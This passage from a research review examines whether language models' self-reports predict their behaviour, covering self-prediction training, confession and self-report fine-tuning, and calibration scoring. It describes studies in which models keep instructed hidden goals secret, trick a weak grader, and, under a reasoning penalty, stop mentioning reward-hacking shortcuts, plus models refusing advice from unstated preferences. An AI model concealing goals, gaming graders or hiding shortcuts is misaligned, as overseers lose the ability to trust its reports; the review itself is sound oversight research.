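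A more flattering answer can also be more accurate. On the evaluation with higher-scoring wrong answers, direct self-reports were too low by only 2 percentage points on average, while answers about agents in general were too high by 31. Across all nine evaluations, asking about agents in general made errors less one-sided, reducing the average understatement from 19 points to 7. It did not make individual estimates more accurate, since the average error, ignoring direction, was 27 points, compared with 25 for self-reports. Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison of flattering answers after seeing the test results, so it was not one of the claims they had set out in advance.

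### Broad traits and specific intentions

Earlier research often gave models human personality questionnaires, which describe someone in broad terms such as "agreeable" or "conscientious". *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more specific questions would predict behaviour better. It compared a Big Five personality questionnaire with one based on the Theory of Planned Behaviour, which links a particular action to a person's attitude, intention, perceived social pressure and sense of control. A Big Five item might ask whether the model is cautious, while a Planned Behaviour item asks whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in the game it is about to play.

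The researchers tested 11 models on four tasks: a card game about risk, a test of yielding to social pressure, a test of whether the model reports its confidence honestly, and a test of implicit bias. They ran each model about 54 times per task, varying the temperature, random seed and instructions. The questionnaire and the task were sometimes in the same conversation and sometimes in separate ones. The correlations show whether a model's behaviour changed along with its questionnaire answers from run to run.

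In the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour in the first three tasks with an average correlation of 0.40, similar to the correlation for such questions in people. The Big Five questions predicted almost nothing, with correlations of at most 0.07 on those tasks. Only 3 of their 88 correlations were statistically significant, about as many as expected by chance, and two of those were in the wrong direction.

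Moving the task to a separate conversation changed the results for the specific questions. The last column below shows how closely the behaviour itself matched between the two arrangements.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Yielding to social pressure | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
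| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For social pressure, the models gave fairly similar answers to the questionnaire in both arrangements, but their behaviour changed when the questionnaire was no longer in the conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had been influencing the behaviour it seemed to predict. This agrees with the near-zero correlation that Blandfort and Pawar found for direct self-reports about giving in to users. A tester who wants to predict behaviour in ordinary use should therefore ask for the self-report in one conversation and measure behaviour in another.

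The honesty result is more favourable, because most of the correlation remained in separate conversations. The generic-agent control doesn't refute it, because a fixed picture of how AI agents behave would stay the same from run to run and couldn't by itself explain why a model's answers and behaviour changed together. But the different instructions might have affected both, and another model that read them might have predicted the changes equally well. Kocielnik and colleagues didn't include that comparison. They also note that a few models account for much of the remaining effect. Across all four tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 still had a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations.

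The implicit-bias result is stable, but models gave more stereotyped responses when they more strongly stated an intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as agreeing with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. A self-report can therefore contain information and still mislead a developer who hasn't checked it against behaviour.

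Giving models detailed characters to play made their questionnaire answers more consistent between conversations, but it didn't establish a link between those answers and behaviour in any of the nine models that had lost it or never had it.

### Tests that don't ask for a self-description

Ackerman used games, rather than questionnaires, in which a model can do well if it knows something about its own answers. In the Delegate Game, the model sees a difficult question and can either answer it or pass it to a teammate whose past results it has seen. The aim is for the two to get as many right answers as possible. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should give the teammate the questions it is likely to get wrong itself.

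The model might instead pass on questions that merely look difficult. Ackerman adjusted for features such as a question's subject, length and human-rated difficulty. For some models, the adjustment also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these adjustments, many recent models still tended to keep the questions they had answered correctly in an earlier test. The effect was modest, with a partial correlation of at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions.

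Whether a model answered correctly is only a rough measure of how sure it was. Ackerman could measure uncertainty more directly in models that provide the probabilities behind their answers. This measure's correlation with the decision to delegate reached almost 0.5 for the best model. Misleading signs of difficulty also affected the decisions. Several models, for example, delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, even though they answered those more accurately than average. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the team more accurate than its better member alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four question sets.

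In the Second Chance Game, the model sees a question it has answered before, but not its earlier answer. The prompt tells it that the earlier answer was wrong and that it must choose another. To do this reliably, it has to work out what it would have said. Because a model may change its answer for no particular reason, Ackerman compared the results with those from a neutral prompt stating that the earlier answer had been lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told to, but even the best achieved only about half the possible improvement over the neutral prompt. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, the increase couldn't be explained by random choices, deliberately implausible answers or added noise.

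These results are compatible with those of Blandfort and Pawar. A model may be able to give a usable estimate of its confidence on a particular question, yet be unable to predict how often it would misbehave across many situations. The confidence estimate could come from the same processing that produces the answer, but predicting the rate of misbehaviour would require some kind of record or summary of the model's behaviour, and a model has no obvious source for one.

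However, the games don't fully separate a model's knowledge of itself from its knowledge of language models in general. As with the programming contracts, a model could do well in the Delegate Game by recognising questions that most language models find hard. The estimate of how many people would know the answer doesn't adjust for this, but a tester could also control for other models' success rates on each question. In the Second Chance Game, a model might do well by avoiding the answer that most models would give. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones generally did better, so current models may well score higher.

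*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) does include a comparison with other models. A model answered a question and explained its answer, and the researchers measured how much the explanation helped other models predict the first model's behaviour. They then replaced the explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The first model's own explanations helped more in every family tested, even when the model from the other family was stronger. This is better evidence for self-knowledge than a high correlation alone, though it concerns the reasons for a particular answer rather than the frequency of a behaviour.

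*Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the training comparison from *Looking Inward* with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found no such advantage. The models learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect behaviour, but the outsider's predictions were as good as the model's own.

### Preferences that predict advice

Some stated preferences predict behaviour very well. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) showed five unnamed frontier models pairs from a list of 72 possible donation recipients and asked which of the two had the more positive impact on the world. In separate conversations, a simulated user who had won $1,000 asked which of two recipients to give it to. The rankings from the two questions correlated at 0.94 to 0.98.

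These correlations are high partly because the questions are similar. Someone who thinks one charity does more good than another will naturally recommend donating to it. The models' answers are consistent, but they are a weak test of whether a self-report can predict a different kind of behaviour.

Refusals are a better test, because the preference question didn't mention them. When the researchers removed the wording that had encouraged models to answer, all five models refused to advise on recipients they had ranked lower more often than on those they had ranked higher, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. A user could therefore get less help because of a preference that nobody had told the model to act on.

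Preferences had much less effect on how well the models worked. Slama and colleagues gave them reading questions and told them a correct answer would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to a recipient they preferred, but by less than one percentage point. One model showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear effect. On longer tasks with tools, they found no effect in any model, though the tests were too small to detect a slight effect.

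*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also found very consistent preferences in seven models. The researchers could predict some of a model's choices from its others with an average accuracy of 94.4%. But they found a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour, so consistent choices are not enough to show that a preference will affect what a model does elsewhere.

The generic-agent control would show whether a preference is specific to one model. A preference that every assistant shares can still predict what each of them will recommend, which may be all a developer needs. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* gives some reason to doubt that the preferences are model-specific, because it found them generally similar across the models it tested. Slama and colleagues could check this without new experiments, because all five models ranked the same 72 recipients. They could test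 whether each model's ranking predicts that model's advice and refusals better than the other four models' rankings do.

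## Training a model to report on itself, and testing the result

Training might make a model's reports about itself more accurate. Developers have mainly tried rewarding a model for predicting its own behaviour accurately, to improve its self-knowledge, and training it to admit errors, to make its reports more candid. Both methods have worked on tests that resemble the training data, but results on other tests are mixed. Training can also change the behaviour the model is supposed to describe.

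### A reward for accurate forecasts

Suppose an agent states a probability *p* that it will succeed, and *y* is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A reward based on the Brier score falls with the squared error:

reward = 1 − (*p* − *y*)²

If the agent's true chance of success is *q*, it receives 1 − (1 − *p*)² with probability *q* and 1 − *p*² with probability 1 − *q*. Its average reward is therefore

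1 − *q*(1 − *p*)² − (1 − *q*)*p*² = 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)²

Only the last term depends on the probability the agent reports, and it is zero when *p* = *q*. The agent therefore gets its highest average score by reporting the true probability. With a 70% chance of success, it scores 0.79 on average by reporting 70% and 0.70 by reporting 100%.

Squaring the error keeps training from teaching the agent to exaggerate its confidence. If the reward were 1 minus the absolute difference between *p* and *y*, the same agent would earn an average of 0.58 by saying 70% and 0.70 by saying 100%.

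An agent rewarded only for its forecasts could do well by failing on purpose and predicting the failure. An agent that always states the true probability earns 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) on average, which is highest when *q* is 0 or 1. Adding 1 to the reward for each success removes this incentive, because the average total becomes 1 + *q*², which rises with the chance of success.

### Nine questions about a model's own answers

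Zeng and colleagues used squared-error rewards as part of a broader attempt to train self-prediction. They wrote nine kinds of question about a model's own answers and trained the open models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on them.

The ground truth came from running the model several times and counting what it did. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that it would use certain built-in functions when solving a programming exercise, but only one of its five solutions used any of them. Its score was 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)², or about 0.48.

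Other strong models made similar mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that adding a short misleading statement to a school maths problem wouldn't change their answer. When the researchers added it, GPT-5.5 changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten.

The training questions came from about 100 public datasets. A helper model proposed changes to a prompt, the model in training answered the original and changed versions, and the software kept the changes whose effect it confirmed. Numerical predictions received a squared-error reward, while yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers received 1 or 0. Any answer in the right format received another 0.5.

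Training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and becomes more likely to give those that earn a high reward. The tests used four other datasets, covering maths, programming, safety and fairness. The next table shows skill scores (the gain over a simple rule based only on the model's overall behaviour) before and after training on a mixture of all the question types.

| Question to the model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
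|---|---|---|---|
| Will this change to the prompt alter your answer? | −0.11 → 0.00 | −0.07 → −0.09 | 0.08 → −0.03 |
| What will your full answer be? | 0.17 → 0.24 | 0.49 → 0.45 | 0.34 → 0.48 |
| How likely is this change to alter your answer? | −0.11 → −0.02 | −0.07 → −0.07 | −0.05 → −0.04 |
| How likely are you to answer correctly? | −0.05 → 0.03 | −0.03 → 0.00 | 0.01 → −0.04 |
| How confident would you be in your answer? | −0.26 → −0.10 | −0.08 → −0.06 | −0.22 → −0.03 |
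| Which of three changes is most likely to alter your answer? | −0.06 → 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.11 | 0.06 → 0.07 |
| Which part of the prompt affects your answer most? | −0.03 → −0.02 | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.03 → 0.10 |
| Can you write a change that alters your answer? | 0.49 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.64 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| How likely is your answer to have a certain feature? | −0.12 → −0.01 | 0.05 → 0.06 | −0.10 → −0.04 |
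| Average | −0.01 → 0.09 | 0.11 → 0.12 | 0.08 → 0.13 |

The average rose for all three models, but two questions account for most of the final scores. One asks the model to write out its full answer, and the other asks it to write a change to the prompt that would alter that answer. The simple rule can't write anything, so it scores zero on both, and any success by the model counts as skill. The second question also requires little self-knowledge. When asked to change a question about an art society's first annual exhibition so that its answer would be different, one model replaced "first" with "second".

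On the other seven questions, training raised the average from −0.10 for Llama, −0.01 for Qwen and −0.03 for GPT-OSS to almost exactly zero for all three. It removed errors that had made the models worse than the simple rule, but on average it didn't make them better than the rule. The main exception was choosing which of three changes would alter an answer, where all three models ended above zero.

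The question about answering correctly is the closest to an outcome forecast, and Zeng and colleagues also trained each model on that question alone. The scores afterwards were −0.02 for Llama, −0.01 for Qwen and −0.03 for GPT-OSS, so even direct training didn't produce forecasts better than the base rate.

Some of the improvement came from models giving more answers in a readable format. Early in training, a model sometimes reached its length limit while still reasoning and scored zero because it never gave an answer. Zeng and colleagues estimate that better self-prediction accounted for 88% of Qwen's improvement, 45% of Llama's and 38% of GPT-OSS's, with the increase in readable answers accounting for the rest.

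A model can also earn the full reward for the wrong reason. In one training example, the model had to predict how confident it would be in its response. It answered 95%, explaining that it was sure it could "correctly explain the requested format". The number was close enough to the label to earn the full reward, although the model hadn't considered the task it was supposed to be confident about.

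### Whether the training carries over

When Zeng and colleagues trained Llama only to estimate how likely a change was to alter its answer, its scores rose on all nine questions. This didn't hold for every model or question. Training Qwen only to report its confidence lowered its average score from 0.11 to 0.07, and training it only to predict its full answer lowered its score on that question from 0.49 to 0.33.

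They also tried more complex training data from conversations with many turns. The model had to predict how a judge would rate its behaviour on a scale of 1 to 10 after a change earlier in the conversation. This training improved Llama's and GPT-OSS's average scores on the nine shorter questions but reduced Qwen's.

The training method made a large difference. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate prepared answers instead of trying out its own. Llama's average score fell from −0.01 to −0.07 after supervised fine-tuning on one question, but rose to 0.07 after reinforcement learning on the same question. The supervised version often wrote gibberish when given a different question, which a team could have missed if it tested only on the training question.

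### No consistent advantage in predicting oneself

Zeng and colleagues tested for privileged access by having the trained models predict one another's answers. The question they used was how likely a change was to alter an answer.

As expected, Qwen and GPT-OSS each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. Qwen had a skill score of 0.13 in predicting itself, while GPT-OSS scored 0.07 in predicting Qwen. GPT-OSS scored 0.13 in predicting itself, while Qwen scored 0.09 in predicting GPT-OSS. But Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a model's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is predicting itself.

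If another model predicts just as well, a developer could ask that model instead and avoid the risk that training changes the original's behaviour.

### Labels that go out of date

Most of the labels in this training came from the model before training began, but the final evaluation measured the trained model's behaviour. If training changed that behaviour, the model was learning to give answers that were no longer true.

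Suppose the billing agent originally asks before altering tests in 50% of runs. Its developers train it to report 50%, but the training also changes its behavior, and it now asks in only 30% of runs. The 50% it reports still matches the training label but is now 20 percentage points too high.

Zeng and colleagues argue that the old labels are a reasonable approximation because their training changes the model only slightly. To test this, they periodically remeasured the behaviour during training and replaced the labels. They report no significant difference in performance, but the detailed results are more complicated.

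The comparison the researchers cite for this used supervised fine-tuning and measured the AUROC for predicting whether a change would alter the answer. With their preferred format for the training answers, the AUROC was 0.73 without new labels and 0.72 to 0.73 with them. With a simpler format, it was 0.67 without new labels and 0.63 to 0.69 with them.

With reinforcement learning, the method behind the main results, every run with new labels scored lower. The AUROC was 0.70 without new labels and between 0.67 and 0.51 with them, and 0.51 is close to guessing. Replacing more labels at a time lowered the score further, possibly because labels that change during training are harder to learn. On the full set of nine questions, though, the run with the fewest replacements scored 0.039, almost the same as the 0.037 for a run with the old labels. The experiment gives no reason to prefer new labels,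 but it doesn't show that old ones are harmless.

One advantage of old labels is that a model can't earn more reward by making its behaviour easier to predict, because its new behaviour doesn't affect the labels. It could if the labels were constantly updated.

The training may also have affected behaviour outside the nine questions. In a separate test where another model tried to provoke misconduct, the trained versions of GPT-OSS behaved worse on average than the original, even when the other model had no access to their self-reports. The final scores in the main experiment are still valid measures of self-prediction, because they compare the trained models' predictions with their current behaviour rather than with the old labels.

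### When a model describes its former self

Blandfort and Pawar measured this problem directly. They fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, including how readily the models agreed. After fine-tuning, they measured the behaviour again and compared each model's predictions with both the old and the new results.

| Model | Change in behaviour | Correlation before training | Lower of the two correlations after training | Difference between the two |
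|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.04 | −0.17 | 0.71 | 0.01 |

Every model's predictions improved, whichever set of results they were compared with. But the choice of results strongly affected the scores of the models whose behaviour had changed most. Llama's two correlations differed by 0.20, and Blandfort and Pawar conclude that it was partly describing its earlier behaviour. The choice made little difference for Gemma and DeepSeek, whose behaviour had barely changed.

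A developer could repeatedly measure the model's new behaviour and train on it until the model's self-reports match its behaviour. One round was nearly enough for Gemma. It was not enough for Llama, and another round might change Llama's behaviour again.

The same fine-tuning also improved self-reports on DiscrimEval, the test of whether models treat demographic groups differently. Gemma's correlation rose by 0.41. But the average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor of Gemma's, by 0.12, because the training had made Gemma more typical. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 that might reflect self-knowledge. The corresponding figures were 0.14 for DeepSeek, 0.09 for Llama and 0.07 for Qwen. Self-reports did not improve consistently on the exam questions or on the test in which users dispute correct answers.

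### One answer or a general tendency

In another experiment, Blandfort and Pawar trained models on 30,000 examples of a narrower task, based on earlier work by Binder and colleagues. In this task, a model sees one prompt and predicts a property of the answer it would give, such as the second word. The researchers then tested whether this training also helped the models predict how often they behave in certain ways.

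| Model | Accuracy on single prompts | Correlation for general self-reports | Correlation when shown the exact test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.40 → 0.33 |

Training improved Llama substantially on single prompts. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 43.2% of the time. The untrained model was barely better than that rule, and after training it was 30 percentage points better. But its general self-reports hardly changed, so a team that judged them by the single-prompt test would have been badly misled.

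Training on rates, by contrast, improved models' general self-reports on some topics but didn't consistently help when the models saw the exact test items.

One possible explanation, from Blandfort and Pawar, is that when a model reads a prompt, its calculations already contain information about the answer it will give, so training may only need to teach the model to report it. A rate across many situations isn't present in any single calculation. Training can teach the model to associate a topic with a number, but that number won't help with a new topic.

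They have not tested this explanation but propose several ways to do so. One is to show a model all the test items together and ask for an overall rate, then show it the items one at a time and average its predictions. If the model has trouble combining information across situations, the second method should work better. Researchers could also look inside an open model for information about its own rates that it fails to report.

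### Teaching models to admit errors

The second method trains a model to be more open about what it already knows, without trying to give it new information about itself. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used this method, which they call self-report fine-tuning, on GPT-4.1. The training uses short conversations. The model answers a factual question, correctly or incorrectly, a user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly.

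The training set had only 385 high-school-level questions. Each appeared once with a correct answer and once with a false one, making 770 examples. The researchers trained the model on both of its turns, so it learned both to give false answers half the time and to admit them.

The researchers then tested the model in four long simulated tasks that had little in common with the training questions. They gave it instructions containing an ordinary assignment and a hidden goal, which they told it to keep secret. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had a hidden goal. They also ran controls without one.

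The trained model nearly always admitted to a hidden goal, while the untrained model never did. The trained model made false admissions in at most 1% of control runs. Its average F1 score, which is high only if a model admits most real goals and makes few false admissions, was 0.98. By asking follow-up questions, the researchers recovered between 28% and 100% of the goal's details from the trained model, depending on the task, and none from the untrained model. Giving the trained model an innocent cover story that it could use instead reduced the share of details recovered in only one of the four tasks.

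The training changed what the model said about its hidden goals, but the model still completed them about as often as before. Its confessions described its instructions, and it reported goals whether or not it had achieved them, so a developer would still need to check the log to find out what it had done.

The wording of the question also mattered. The trained model was more willing to say it had a hidden goal, or hadn't been fully transparent, than to say its answers were harmful. Some of the hidden goals weren't clearly harmful, so part of this difference may reflect accurate reporting. Li and colleagues also suspect that earlier training made the model reluctant to describe itself as harmful or unsafe.

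The training also made the model less obedient in general, which may explain some of the confessions, since confessing meant disobeying an instruction to keep its goal secret. When a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, the model followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues doubt that reduced obedience was the main cause of the confessions, but they recommend tests in which an honest answer doesn't require disobedience.

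The hidden goals were also written in the model's instructions, so the model could just repeat them. A goal acquired during training might be much harder for the model to put into words. At most, this experiment shows that the model would report such a goal if it could.

### Whether to train on the model's own mistakes

Li and colleagues tested whether they could train a model to be honest without also training it to give false answers. They inserted false answers into the conversations and trained the model only on its admissions. Detection fell sharply on two tasks, and they could no longer recover any details of the hidden goals.

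A likely reason is that the model had almost nothing to correct. Before training, it recognised false answers to these easy questions and admitted them 99% of the time. Training it only to give false answers, without admissions, reduced this to 72%. The full method therefore creates some dishonesty and then trains the model to overcome it.

A further experiment tested whether the improvement came from training the model to be honest or to be accurate. The researchers chose very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave wrong answers, usually the same one each time. They trained one version to admit that these answers were false, which was correct but contradicted what the model seemed to believe, and it lost most of the improvement in the hidden-goal tests. They trained another version to call its usual wrong answer true and the correct answer false, and it kept much of the improvement.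 The method appears to work by teaching the model to say what it believes, so its reports are accurate only when those beliefs are correct.

Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid using deliberate falsehoods by using mistakes that GPT-4.1 made naturally. They sampled ten answers to each of many exam questions and kept the questions that the model got right between 40% and 80% of the time. One version of the training used the model's own wrong answers, and the other used wrong answers that the model had never given to the same questions.

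| | Wrong answers the model never gave | The model's own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on facts that the original model knew | 48% | 11% |
| Ability to separate wrong answers from right ones when told to conceal mistakes | 48 points | 5 points |

(The second row is the share of wrong answers that the model confessed to, minus the share of right answers that it falsely called wrong.)

Training the model on its own mistakes largely preserved its knowledge, given that the original model also got 9% of the same factual questions wrong when retested. But it removed most of the benefit. On hidden-goal tasks, detection was nearly perfect for the version trained on outside answers and much worse for the version trained on its own mistakes. Chaurasia and colleagues regard this as a negative result.

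The two studies seem to contradict each other because they use "on-policy" differently. The term normally describes answers that a model produces itself. Li and colleagues use it for false answers that they have trained the model to produce, while Chaurasia and colleagues use it only for mistakes the model already made before training. The results are compatible. The method works best when the model learns to say things it knows are false and then admit that they are false. Natural mistakes include fewer such answers, because a model that gives a wrong answer may believe it.

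An experiment by Chaurasia and colleagues counts against that explanation. They compared wrong answers that the model gave 13% of the time with ones it gave 65% of the time. If belief were the problem, the less frequent answers should have worked better, but the results were nearly identical. Still, an answer that a model gives 13% of the time may be an honest guess. The experiment can't show what happens as belief approaches zero, because only the outside answers are in that range.

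The studies also give different impressions of how much the training reduces the model's accuracy. Li and colleagues found no significant loss on three difficult benchmarks once they asked the model to reason step by step. Chaurasia and colleagues tested the original method on simpler factual questions, closer to those used in training, and found that the model got 43% of them wrong. The original GPT-4.1 had answered all of these questions correctly.

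Such a model would be a poor assistant but could still be useful as an auditor. Li and colleagues had the ordinary GPT-4.1 do the work, then gave its transcript to the trained version and questioned that version instead. Detection was only slightly worse, although the trained version recovered fewer details and became vulnerable to cover stories.

### Confessions with a separate reward

OpenAI has tried a method in which the model completes an ordinary training task and then writes a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed them and what it is unsure about. Another model rewards the confession for accuracy. The method doesn't teach the model to make mistakes, and it is meant to let the model admit a fault without being penalized.

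In tests on other kinds of tasks, the trained model's confessions mentioned its actual misconduct somewhat more often. But it isn't clear that the model had become more honest, because the untrained model already confessed quite well. When OpenAI's researchers examined the untrained model's inaccurate confessions, they found no deliberate omissions. If there was little dishonesty to remove, the model may have improved by learning to write more thorough confessions.

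The final tests used a different grading question, which asked whether the confession described one particular kind of misconduct. This is the researchers' answer to a simpler objection, that the model had only learned what its grader liked. But a longer confession is more likely to mention the misconduct the grader is looking for. On some tests, the trained model also confessed slightly more often to misconduct that hadn't occurred.

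In a more promising experiment, a model learned during training to trick a weak grader into accepting text with the wrong number of words per line. Its confessions improved at the same time, until it almost always admitted the error. But the researchers did not do a comparison run without confession training. They expect that confessions wouldn't have improved in such a run, while a critic thinks they might have. More thorough reports would be useful to a developer either way, but only a test in which the model lies without confession training can show whether the method reduces lying.

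### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

Training can also make a model less open. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes this happening in a small training run, separate from any production model. The model sometimes took shortcuts that earned a reward without properly doing the task. A penalty for these shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning, where it often mentioned them.

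Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number that the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was getting slightly better.

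Google also examined a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline in the other run.

A final report to a user differs from reasoning, but a similar penalty could affect both. If the billing agent loses reward whenever it reports a failed test, it can earn more by fixing the fault or by leaving the failure out of its report. Its developers can tell which it has learned only by checking both the finished program and the report.

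## Explaining a gap between training-time and formal results

Suppose a team checks the billing agent's reports of success and failure at a training checkpoint and finds that 75.5% are right. Later, in a formal evaluation of the finished model, 49.5% are right. The agent may have become worse at judging its own work, but the tasks, the grader and the wording of the question have probably changed too. Some of these changes can cause a drop this large even if the agent reports exactly as it did before.

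The best evidence would come from a study that followed one agent's self-reports through a series of checkpoints and then through a formal test of the finished model. A short literature search found no such study. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) comes closest. It describes training an agent based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence that it would succeed at each step of a text-based household task. Training reduced the agent's expected calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. Its AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the reward, compared with 0.02 for an agent trained only to give its confidence in the right format.

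These figures compare the agent before and after training. They don't compare a training-time check with a formal test, so the possible causes of a gap must be inferred from separate experiments, some of which tested models that answer single questions rather than agents.

### Harder tasks and stricter graders

In the earlier example of 200 runs, the agent succeeded 140 times and failed 60 times. It claimed success in 95% of its successful runs and admitted failure in 30% of its failed ones. Suppose the formal test has harder tasks, so only 60 of 200 runs succeed, but the agent reports at the same rates. It then correctly claims success in 57 runs (95% of 60) and admits failure in 42 (30% of 140).

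accuracy = (57 + 42) / 200 = 49.5%

Suppose instead that the tasks stay the same but a stricter grader passes only 60 of the original 140 successes. The agent's reports don't change. If its claims don't depend on which runs the new grader rejects, it reported success in 57 of the 60 runs that still pass and failure in 4 (5%) of the 80 that now count as failures. Adding the 18 original failures it reported correctly gives 22 correctly reported failures.

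accuracy = (57 + 22) / 200 = 39.5%

| | Original check | Harder tasks | Stricter grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 140 | 60 | 60 |
| Successes reported as successes | 133 | 57 | 57 |
| Failures reported as failures | 18 | 42 | 22 |
| Accuracy | 75.5% | 49.5% | 39.5% |
| Claim precision | 76.0% | 36.8% | 32.6% |
| Failure disclosure rate | 30.0% | 30.0% | 15.7% |
| Skill score (percentage points) | 5.5 | −20.5 | −30.5 |

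Harder tasks and a stricter grader each produce 80 more failures. The failures from harder tasks are ordinary ones, and the agent notices or admits 24 of them. The stricter grader instead fails runs that had looked like successes, and the agent reported failure in only 4 of these. The difference of 20 runs accounts for the 10 percentage points between the two results.

The assumption about which runs the grader rejects makes little difference here. Accuracy would be 42.5% if the grader rejected all seven successes that the agent wrongly reported as failures, and 35.5% if it rejected none of them.

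The assumption about unchanged habits matters more. On a harder task, the agent might fail with an obvious crash, which it would easily notice, or with a subtle error that it would miss. A tester should therefore measure the failure disclosure rate again on the harder tasks instead of reusing the old one.

### How the mix of tasks affects discrimination

AUROC depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty, but not directly on the share of runs that succeed. Suppose half the tasks in a training-time check are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. An agent that forecasts 90% for every easy task and 10% for every hard one has an AUROC of 0.90. If the formal test contains only the hard tasks, the same agent forecasts 10% every time and its AUROC falls to 0.5.

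Something similar may apply to the agent Hathidara trained. It learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it had more trouble telling successful from failed attempts at the same task. Its AUROC would probably fall on a set of equally difficult tasks.

Run length can matter too. In a separate part of the study, Hathidara trained models on recorded runs in three simulated environments, where their stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85. A simple formula using only the step number and the length of the model's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. After adjusting for both, the trained models' confidence was still somewhat informative (0.63, 0.68 and 0.81). But a score from short training-time runs may not hold in a formal test with much longer ones.

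### A base-rate effect in a real training run

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a training run in which the score changed a lot although the model's confidence hardly changed. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions, rewarding correct answers and accurate confidence. They divided the run into windows of about 43 steps, most with around 27,000 answers.

| Training steps | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Expected calibration error |
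|---|---|---|---|
| 0–42 | 72.3% | 91.7% | 0.194 |
| 215–257 | 80.9% | 93.0% | 0.121 |
| 344–386 | 68.8% | 91.0% | 0.222 |
| 387–429 | 78.7% | 92.2% | 0.135 |

In all eleven windows of the run, the calibration error equals average confidence minus accuracy, to within 0.001. The model's stated confidence stayed a little over 90%, so its calibration error moved in the opposite direction to its accuracy. A developer who looked only at the calibration error could wrongly conclude that the model had learned to judge itself by step 257 and forgotten how by step 386.

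The choice of score can even determine whether a model appears to improve or get worse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning improved the Brier score and calibration error during training but worsened AUROC, which measures discrimination. A team that reported calibration during training and discrimination in the formal test could easily mistake the difference between the scores for a difference between the two settings.

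### What stricter grading does in practice

The constructed grader rejects more than half of the successes, which may be less extreme than it seems. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of open-source projects to review code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and they would not have accepted many of the changes. METR cautions that the models had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback.

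An agent's claim that the tests passed can be true even if a maintainer rejects its work. If a team scores every claim as a claim of success, it will mark that claim false, and the agent will look less accurate when the team moves from automated tests to human review.

A stricter grader can also change which model comes first. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, cites an experiment in which stronger tests changed rankings on two versions of SWE-bench in roughly 25% to 41% of cases. Two checkpoints could swap places in the same way, so the one with the best training-time score may not do best in the formal test.

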